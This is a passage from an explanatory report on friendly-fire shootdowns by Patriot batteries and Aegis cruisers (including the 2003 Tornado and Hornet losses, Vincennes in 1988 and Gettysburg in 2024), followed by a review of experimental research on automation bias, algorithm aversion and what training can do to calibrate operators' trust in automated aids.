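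Riggs's account of the night relies on unnamed sources. It describes another crew, about 100 miles south of the battery that fired, who had orders to shoot at White's companion, whose Hornet had also begun to appear as a missile on their screen. Because they were further away, they had more time to examine the flight data, and they held their fire. The crew that fired could have called up the same kind of data to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the launchers fired before anyone did. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators could not replay what the crews had seen.

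### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The laboratory gave the job to Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His team read the inquiry reports, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

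Hawley traced the shootdowns to decisions that designers and commanders had made years before. The designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the crew, without asking whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers never fully fixed this and the crews' training did not cover it. The army assumed that operators would catch the errors without anyone having tested whether they could.

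Patriot units valued "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of drills, in which soldiers repeated a fixed sequence until they could do it without mistakes and an evaluator passed them. Drills work for tasks that are the same every time, such as setting up the launchers, but they do little to prepare an operator for a wrong symbol on the display. The army's board of inquiry criticized the "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Units also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

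The result was what Vane called "unwarranted trust in automation", a phrase Hawley repeated in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Hawley concluded that a highly automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew becomes a "de facto fully automated system". In the Tornado shootdown, for example, soldiers decided to fire, according to the British account, but they had almost nothing to base the decision on except the computer's symbol and the missing IFF reply.

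For this reason, Hawley distrusts rules that only require human control. Air defence systems had long required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in his experience the army could meet the requirement with "a warm body at the system's control station". In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) proposed a stricter definition that requires the decision to shoot to come from conscious problem solving rather than from going along with the machine.

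Hawley had warned against the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. A technical specialist on the army's investigation told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in Iraq. But Hawley says his field is good at predicting the kinds of errors that will occur and very weak at predicting how many will occur or when, so a commander in 2003 could not have used the paper to estimate how likely a shootdown was.

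### How the Defense Science Board saw it

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, also studied the shootdowns. It called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but named three shortfalls, the first two of which extended well beyond Patriot.

Mode 4 IFF (identification friend or foe) had performed "very poorly". Training exercises had shown the same weakness for years, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a fix. According to an Army briefing that Government Executive obtained, aircraft transponders had jammed in earlier tests because too many stations were querying them at once.

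Patriot, radar aircraft and warships did not routinely share what they detected, because the links and the software for matching tracks did not exist, and a battery could be "very much alone". The panel also found that the armed forces tended to assume that this sharing was routine.

The third shortfall was in how Patriot operated. Its largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns amounted to only one per 20,500 sorties, but they made up 18% of all engagements because there were so few real missiles to engage. To bring that share down to 1%, the batteries could have made no more than about one such mistake per 450,000 sorties.

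Hawley and the panel agreed that operators needed more control and harder training, with what the panel called "unbriefed surprises". They differed mainly in emphasis, with the panel starting from equipment and information and Hawley from the people using them. The Tornado case supports the panel's view, because a working transponder would have saved the aircraft regardless of the crew's training. The Hornet case fits Hawley's account better. If the missile track was false, no transponder could have identified it as friendly, but an officer who understood the automatic mode would not have given that order. But the crew who spared the other Hornet needed time as well as judgment.

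Broken transponders, missing codes and badly planned routes had little to do with automation, and would have endangered aircraft even if crews had operated the Patriots manually. But the automated system mislabelled a jet as a missile, which made the crew believe they had no time to check. The automated system also fired the missiles at the Hornet.

### What the army changed, and whether it lasted

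The quickest change came from the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations. After Patriot shot down the Hornet, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its approval, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. The restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody learned what harm the restriction might have done.

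By December 2004 the army had added satellite radios at battalion level and changed the software that identifies and matches tracks, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). The army later replaced the improvised standby rule with a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to explicitly approve each engagement. It also tried a larger team in the battalion command post, similar to the one in a Navy Aegis cruiser's combat information centre, because two people in a van could no longer manage the battle. Instructors began to use scenarios like those of 2003 and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications.

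Training proved harder to change than equipment. Hawley's team and the air defence school successfully demonstrated a course based on repeated practice with difficult cases and expert feedback. Units then acquired the extra training equipment, but the army did not restructure its courses around the method.

Tests of later software suggest that much remained to be done. In a 2006 trial, Hawley's team saw mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, "all-too-frequently". The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found that operating the new software took more expertise than the army's training standard provided. In its report for fiscal 2013, DOT&E again called training inadequate for complex engagements, and noted that the army had transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators elsewhere before the trial. It repeated the criticism for fiscal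 2017, and was still asking for a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target, the type of weapon the crew had mistaken the Tornado for. A year later, DOT&E judged the latest version at least as effective as the previous one, but found the same training shortfalls and new problems in how people and the system worked together. The details are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how often a crew today would fire on a friendly aircraft.

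In 2017, Hawley judged that the most important reform had been the army's acceptance that Patriot could be wrong. But courses were not much longer than before, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley wanted to keep the automatic mode because he thought it necessary against a mass missile attack. But after 35 years with the system, he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" could mean for people who must watch a machine for hours and then overrule it within a minute.

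## Why do warship crews still mistake harmless aircraft for threats?

Navy cruisers had large command teams before the army tried out similar ones for Patriot. A cruiser's specialists work together in a room called the combat information centre, and they can see much further than a Patriot battery with a broken radio link. Yet in 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, and in 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet and nearly hit another.

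Both ships used Aegis, the navy's radar and weapons system. Its radar follows many objects at once, and its computers combine these tracks with IFF replies and with reports that other ships send over a data link. The crew see the result on consoles and large screens, and the system guides the ship's missiles. In 1988 Aegis could not distinguish one type of aircraft from another, and the radar operators on *Vincennes* could not judge an aircraft's size. The crew had to identify each aircraft from its height, speed, course, IFF replies and radar emissions, and from whether it answered the radio. In both shootdowns a human, the captain, decided to fire.

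### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

In the summer of 1988, US warships were protecting tankers in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. An Iraqi jet had hit the US frigate *Stark* by mistake the year before, and captains had since received clearer orders that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the events of 3 July from the data tapes of the US cruiser *Vincennes* and its crew's testimony.

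At 06:43 GMT *Vincennes* opened fire on a group of Iranian gunboats. Four minutes later, Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The cruiser's radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, and a crewman labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule, but the flight was 27 minutes late. Meanwhile one of the ship's two main guns jammed. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the crew turned the ship so hard at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre.

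The airliner was transmitting its assigned code in Mode 3, the IFF mode that civil and military aircraft share. But about three minutes after take-off, the identification supervisor saw a code in Mode 2, which only military aircraft use. Intelligence reports linked that code to Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14. The main Aegis computer never attached a Mode 2 code to the airliner, and Fogarty thought the signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor had selected the airliner's track as it left the airport, but the area his IFF set was querying stayed on the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. A transponder on the runway would normally have been below the horizon, but the weather that morning carried radio signals much further than usual.

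The captain told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. One officer stood up and said the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. When it reached 20 miles, the captain held his fire, partly because it was emitting no radar signals.

The captain then heard that the airliner was diving, although the tapes show that it climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The figures he received were correct until it was about 15 miles away. After that the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began to report that it was losing height and gaining speed, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. His own display would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence had the same figure on his console but passed the report on without looking. The captain decided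 to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. By then he had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds.

Fogarty never fully explained the false reports. The coordinator may have read out only the range, which was falling, and listeners may have mistaken it for the altitude. Several men remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea.

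Many later accounts also blame a change of track number. *Vincennes* first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, but the number soon changed to 4131. About two minutes before the launch, a crewman briefly called up 4474, which by then belonged to another aircraft 110 miles away. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the crew later reported for the airliner, whose true speed was about 380. But the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet, not the 7,800 that the crew reported. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 and ruled out a mix-up on the data link. Someone could still have asked about the old number and received the wrong aircraft's data, but his findings do not support this conjecture.

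### What investigators meant by "scenario fulfillment"

The tapes and the testimony differed so much that Fogarty asked for a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress settles on an account of what is happening and unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. On this view, once the coordinator believed that an F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings, he expected it to dive and perceived a dive.

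The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. US ships in the region had issued 150 radio challenges in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week, and Iran's last confirmed air attack on a ship had been in February. A crew that judged mainly by the radio challenges would have greatly overestimated the chance that an unknown aircraft was hostile.

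The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can check what the coordinator perceived. The tapes also did not record what the captain and his closest advisers had on their screens. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Fogarty could not establish whether they reached that conclusion independently. If they had heard it over the same voice circuit, their agreement added almost no evidence of a descent.

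The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Its captain saw it at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, because of its course, its lack of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and what earlier flights had done. Two of his crew thought it was an airliner and said they had told an officer, but he did not remember hearing this. *Sides* had an easier decision, since it was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading towards it. Even so, the captain's judgement shows that a trained officer could interpret the evidence correctly at the time.

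### Did the errors cause the shootdown?

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about this. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the final report of a dive "may have been pivotal", and he wrote a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser for not checking it. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had the letter withdrawn. He argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact from a military airfield, flying towards a ship in combat and not answering the ship's calls. An attacker could also have used a civilian code as a disguise.

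Crowe was probably right that the Mode 2 reading alone was not decisive, but he was less convincing about altitude. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, and he thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. This is close to the opposite of automation bias, because the officers believed their colleagues instead of the correct computer data.

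Still, the equipment made the error easier to make. The large screens could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on the smaller console displays. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens and making the IFF query area follow the selected track. Jeffrey Ding traces problems like these to the way the navy developed the software.

The pilot's silence, which Crowe considered suspicious, also had an innocent explanation. The crew of *Vincennes* sent some warnings on a military frequency and the rest on the civilian emergency frequency, which the pilot was probably not monitoring while he climbed and spoke to air traffic control. The crew also did not name the flight or quote its IFF code, so even if the pilot heard a warning, he might not have known it was meant for him.

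### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

*Gettysburg* was one of the warships accompanying the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and directed the strike group's air defence. The group entered the Red Sea in mid-December 2024, about a week before the shootdown, to fight the Houthis, an Iran-backed force in Yemen that had been attacking ships for more than a year. The navy released a heavily redacted command investigation in December 2025. The most detailed accounts of the investigation are TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and a report by Air Force Times.

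The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had rejoined it three days earlier. Its crew took no part in planning the carrier's first strikes on Yemen, which began around 17:00 GMT on 21 December. The carrier's air wing prepared an air defence briefing, but not every ship received it. One official told investigators that the group never had enough training time to find out what did not work and try something else.

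The Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew expected. The carrier strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the captain of the cruiser *Gettysburg*, who called his superiors with concerns. Later, as the jets returned to the carrier, watchstanders on the cruiser came to believe that all of them had landed.

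Several systems could have corrected that belief, but they were working badly. Jets on the Link 16 data network broadcast their positions, which identifies them as friendly. The cruiser had lost the link repeatedly in the preceding days, and again from about 18:00 to just after 21:00 that evening. Investigators also listed a problem with the position reports themselves. The IFF system sometimes showed old replies, left out replies in the encrypted Mode 5 or failed to match them to the right tracks. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account in which the ship's identification systems failed 11 times a day on average. To let a helicopter land, the crew had also reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

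Many of the crew knew about the IFF faults, but nobody had properly reported them up the chain of command. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was failing at that moment, so they had no reason to discount the lack of a friendly reply. On a working system, that would have suggested the aircraft might not be friendly. They tagged two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and then mistook them for cruise missiles.

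Early on 22 December local time (23:25 GMT on 21 December), the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at an F/A-18 that was about to land after refuelling other jets over the Red Sea. The jet's two crew members watched the missile, assuming it was chasing a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18. The pilot accelerated, the missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The cruiser targeted a third jet but did not fire.

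At 23:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed signs that the supposed missile was a friendly aircraft, and somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Even an immediate order might not have prevented the second launch, which came so soon after the first, but the delay left the third aircraft exposed.

### The missing challenge

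U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little training together, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the navy's term for speaking up when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake and persisting until someone deals with it. Investigators found that people at every level had missed warning signs, kept concerns to themselves or relied too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

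The captain received most of the blame. The investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information he had. But they accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor picture of events and a team unable to improve it. The navy replaced him in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess how much risk had built up from bad equipment and limited practice.

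Crew members on *Vincennes* had also failed to challenge each other enough. The officer who suggested that the aircraft was a commercial flight said so only once, and the adviser did not question a shouted report that he could have checked at a glance. But on *Gettysburg*, a sailor who thought that IFF was working and that all the jets had landed had little reason to challenge anyone. A clear warning that IFF had failed would probably have helped more than greater assertiveness.

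The navy has addressed both problems. An officer told reporters that the IFF fault affected other ships as well as cruisers. The navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown and started 15 training initiatives. It has not published evidence of how much either effort has reduced the risk.

### What the two cases have in common

Both crews expected an attack and had recently been fighting off real ones. They also had little time. The airliner was flying six miles a minute, so less than two minutes passed between when it was 20 miles away and when the captain fired. Both crews also had identification data, which may have made them more confident. On *Vincennes*, IFF supplied a military code that belonged to another aircraft, and on *Gettysburg* it failed to show friendly aircraft as friendly.

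In 1988 the crew of *Vincennes* had accurate altitude data and needed to look at it, whereas in 2024 the crew of *Gettysburg* trusted faulty displays and needed to know which ones to doubt. A rule to trust the machine would have helped only the *Vincennes* crew, and general training in scepticism might have made that crew even more willing to believe a colleague's shout over a number on the screen. A crew needs to know how reliable each source is at that moment, which depends on maintenance reports as well as judgment.

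The official verdicts differed partly because the reviewers used different standards. Fogarty judged the captain of the *Vincennes* in 1988 mainly by what his crew had told him, and found that he had acted prudently. The later investigators judged the captain of the *Gettysburg* by all the information available to him. By that standard, the *Vincennes* captain would have been judged more harshly, since his own ship had recorded the airliner climbing.

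Neither case involved a weapon that selected its own target. Perrow's theory fits *Gettysburg* better than *Vincennes*, because several minor faults combined in the *Gettysburg* case in ways the crew did not foresee, while checking a single number might have prevented the mistake on *Vincennes*.

Both cases were also chosen because they are notorious failures, so they don't show how often crews get such decisions right. The Houthis had tried to attack navy ships more than 200 times in the 14 months before the *Gettysburg* shootdown. But in February 2024, during the same campaign, a German warship also fired at an American drone by mistake, Business Insider reported, and missed only because its radar malfunctioned.

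### Friendly fire in the Iran war of 2026

On 1 March 2026 the United States lost three F-15s to friendly fire over Kuwait, without any deaths. Both governments acknowledged the mistake within days but did not explain it. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that anonymous officials had told the Wall Street Journal a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot the jets down, while others suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery. Despite its headline, the article offers no evidence that AI played a part. If a fighter pilot fired, automation may have had little to do with it. If a Patriot fired, investigators would need to establish which mode it was in, how its computer had classified the jets and whether the jets' IFF had replied.

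On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles at shipping and American forces. The pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, Slayton (2026) reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The finding did not establish whether the mistake began with a pilot, a controller, a sensor or software. It was also unclear whether anything had hit the F-16, and a full investigation was under way.

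First accounts of such incidents can be badly wrong. After the *Vincennes* shootdown, Crowe announced that the airliner had been diving, flying outside its air corridor, and traveling at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's investigation contradicted him on all three points.

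## Can training stop people from trusting a machine too much?

Hawley blamed the Patriot shootdowns partly on soldiers who trusted automation too much, but the crew of *Vincennes* overlooked correct computer data. A course that only taught crews to doubt their machines might have saved the Tornado but not the airliner. Training has to teach people to roughly match their trust in a machine to its reliability, which is harder than teaching them to doubt it.

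Three separate mechanisms limit what training can do. People make errors of commission when they act on a machine's wrong advice, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did. They make errors of omission when they miss something because the machine did not flag it. And when people only monitor a machine, their attention fades within an hour and their skills over months or years.

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this last problem. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they do not know how to automate. The operator then has to watch a process in which almost nothing happens, although vigilance research had found that even highly motivated people cannot do this well for more than about half an hour. When the machine fails, the operator must take over after months without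 practice, in unusual conditions that require more skill than routine work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

### A flight simulator with a faulty assistant

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did the same simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight short flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressing a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. For half of them, an automated aid announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and map were always correct.

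Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on their screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

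These students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. So people can underrate a machine's accuracy and still fail to check it. The students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

Even so, the aid improved their overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They got about 11 more right where the aid worked and about six fewer where it failed. By these figures, the aid would do more harm than good if each mistake it caused were nearly twice as harmful as each mistake it prevented. That may or may not be true in air defence, where missing a missile and misidentifying an airliner can each kill hundreds of people.

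### What instructions changed

In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Skitka told some students that they *could* check the aid's instructions and others that they *must*. A third group got an explanation of both kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half of all crews also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

Only the explanation helped. Students who received it followed, on average, 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could check. That difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a short briefing, but the students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The order to check, the on-screen prompt and the addition of a second crew member had no measurable effect. Sagan's social shirking would predict the result for the second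 crew member, but that person also had arithmetic problems to do while watching the display, and distraction would produce the same result.

None of the remedies reduced errors of omission, possibly because a wrong instruction gives the operator an occasion to check, but a missing alert does not. To catch a problem the aid has missed, the operator has to keep checking everything, which is the work the aid was supposed to take over.

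*Selective prediction*, in which a system withholds its answer when it is uncertain, does not fully solve the problem of overtrust. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that withholding answers reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, in which a person wrongly concludes that nothing is there. An air defence crew might similarly take a missing label as a sign that an aircraft is harmless.

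Professionals make these errors too. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias*, airline pilots flew simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not appeared, much as the coordinator on *Vincennes* reported a descent that never happened.

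Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments up to that time. They found that complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated task, arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. They also concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, in individuals or in teams. This fits Skitka's results only if "prevent" means "eliminate", because her explanation cut errors of commission by a third but no briefing got rid of the errors.

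### Does it help to know about AI?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described the source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

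People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with about average knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the comparison holds, a short introduction to AI could make soldiers rely on it more than they would with no introduction.

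But these figures count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The average participant identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing can reasonably accept advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests. Skill at the task also mattered nearly as much as knowledge of AI. Participants who got no practice aircraft right switched answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, while those with perfect scores switched 18% of the time. Teaching operators to recognize aircraft might therefore help them resist bad advice as much as teaching them about AI would.

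Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the source had supposedly passed extensive tests (8.5%) as when it was still in testing (4.6%), while civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

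The comparison cannot establish that training caused the difference between the cadets and the civilians. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI had become much more familiar in those three years. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the civilians, and West Point had selected them from a large pool of applicants. Statistical adjustment removes some of these differences but probably not all. A proper test of the training's effect would randomly assign similar cadets to different courses.

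### When people trust the machine too little

The opposite error, often called algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice despite good evidence for relying on it. If a crew ignores a correct missile warning, people the system could have saved may die. An analyst who distrusts a correct warning that a building is a school may approve a strike on it.

Kahn and colleagues found that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and that both groups accepted wrong advice much less often. These figures probably overstate the problem. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, which comes to about 524 trials, close to the 516 the paper reports. That total seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as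 having rejected the AI's advice.

The paper also presents *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, on the grounds that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner. Fogarty's investigation does not support this. Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another, and the officers seem to have overlooked the correct altitude rather than rejected it.

The largest study of military personnel also found aversion. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than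 software, but more detailed information removed the difference (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). Shereshevsky found no sign of automation bias but warns against relying on a single study.

This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a machine over a person, but much weaker evidence that they would catch the machine's mistakes. Someone who approved 70% of wrong targets from a human source and 60% from software would count as averse to the software, even though they approved most of its wrong targets. The effect of the extra detail is also ambiguous, because greater willingness to approve AI-proposed strikes is an improvement only if the proposals are right. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or overly demanding explanations increased misplaced trust, particularly among people who knew little about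 AI. The designs that worked best made people check the output for themselves.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment with 81 trainee officers. They watched video clips of a person approaching Australian soldiers and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those that image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly affected the decisions, even when the researchers darkened and blurred the footage for a second group.

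Correct labels did not significantly improve decisions in one set of clear clips, even though the trainees needed help. In that set, the estimated chance of a correct decision about a person in military clothing was 94% when the person carried a rifle but only 32% when the person carried an oddly shaped camera, so most trainees would have shot the person with the camera. However, only 27 trainees saw the blurred clips, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The trainees could also see the scene for themselves, unlike a Patriot crew looking at a radar symbol.

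### Why it is hard to know how much to trust

A machine's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how far an operator should trust a particular warning. If software in the 2003 campaign had recognized all nine missiles heading for areas that Patriot was defending, and mistaken only one in 1,000 of the 41,000 coalition sorties for a missile, it would have been right 99.9% of the time. Its "aircraft" labels would all have been correct, but 41 of its 50 missile warnings, or 82%, would have been false.

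Crews would trust the missile warnings far too much if they knew only the 99.9% figure, and they might ignore a real warning after dozens of false ones. To avoid both errors, operators need to know how often each kind of output is wrong in their current conditions, which change when the enemy stops firing missiles or when many friendly aircraft are in the air.

Operators can't easily learn from experience how far to trust a system. If it is right 300 times in a row, its error rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the same rule that applies to accident records. Operators also rarely find out about their mistakes. A crew that wrongly labels a distant aircraft as hostile and then loses track of it may never hear that it was an airliner. Each uneventful shift looks like further proof that the machine works, so trust grows whether or not anyone has tested the machine on a difficult case.

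Finding an error by checking also takes a long time when failures are rare. If a check takes 30 seconds and the machine is wrong once in 1,000 times, an operator has to spend more than eight hours checking to find one error. Most people with other work to do will check less, and most of the time nothing bad will happen. This may be why the order to verify had so little effect on Skitka's students. A more accurate machine can therefore make its operators worse at catching the errors that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

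### From the laboratory to combat

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public who had little to lose. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this matters a great deal. Nine of the studies it covered found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, to do tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did tasks from their own field, the bias was much weaker or absent. So laboratory error rates probably overstate how often a competent, motivated operator will accept an obviously wrong output.

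Other differences suggest that real operators may trust the machine more than the participants did. In both aircraft-recognition experiments, people had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's advice, which probably made them more willing to defend their own judgment, whereas a Patriot crew sees the computer's classification first. The participants could also check the advice against a picture, while an operator may have no independent source. And a session of an hour or less cannot reproduce the conditions ten hours into a night watch or after a hundred targets in a day.

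High stakes may not always make people sceptical of a machine, because the nature of the danger matters too. In the Israeli study, high collateral damage made people more cautious about the software, because a mistake would kill others. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed that a missile was about to hit them, so believing the machine was the cautious choice for them.

### What training can do

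The evidence is strongest for specific training. In Skitka's experiment, explaining how people go wrong with automation reduced errors of commission, but a general order to be careful did not. For a Patriot crew, specific training would mean learning which flight paths the software confuses with missiles and what else on the display could expose the mistake. The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that operators will also adjust their trust if someone tells them how reliable a system is. This helps only if the information is true, and in the cadet experiment the advice from the supposedly well-tested source was no more accurate than the rest.

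Some evidence also supports having people practise with faulty outputs. In process-control experiments from the period that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, people who had encountered failures of an automated aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although some still did not check enough. In simulators, instructors can make failures far more common than they are in service and give trainees immediate feedback on what they missed, which real operations seldom provide. Trainees can also practise taking over by hand.

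There is much less reason to expect training to prevent errors of omission, which none of Skitka's remedies reduced, or to keep people alert through long, uneventful watches. Training that reduces excessive trust may weaken justified trust too, since a crew that has just spent a week on false warnings may hesitate over a real one. Skitka's students also flew their test flights immediately after their briefing, whereas a soldier might not meet a serious fault until years after the course.

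## Why does testing miss faults that appear in combat?

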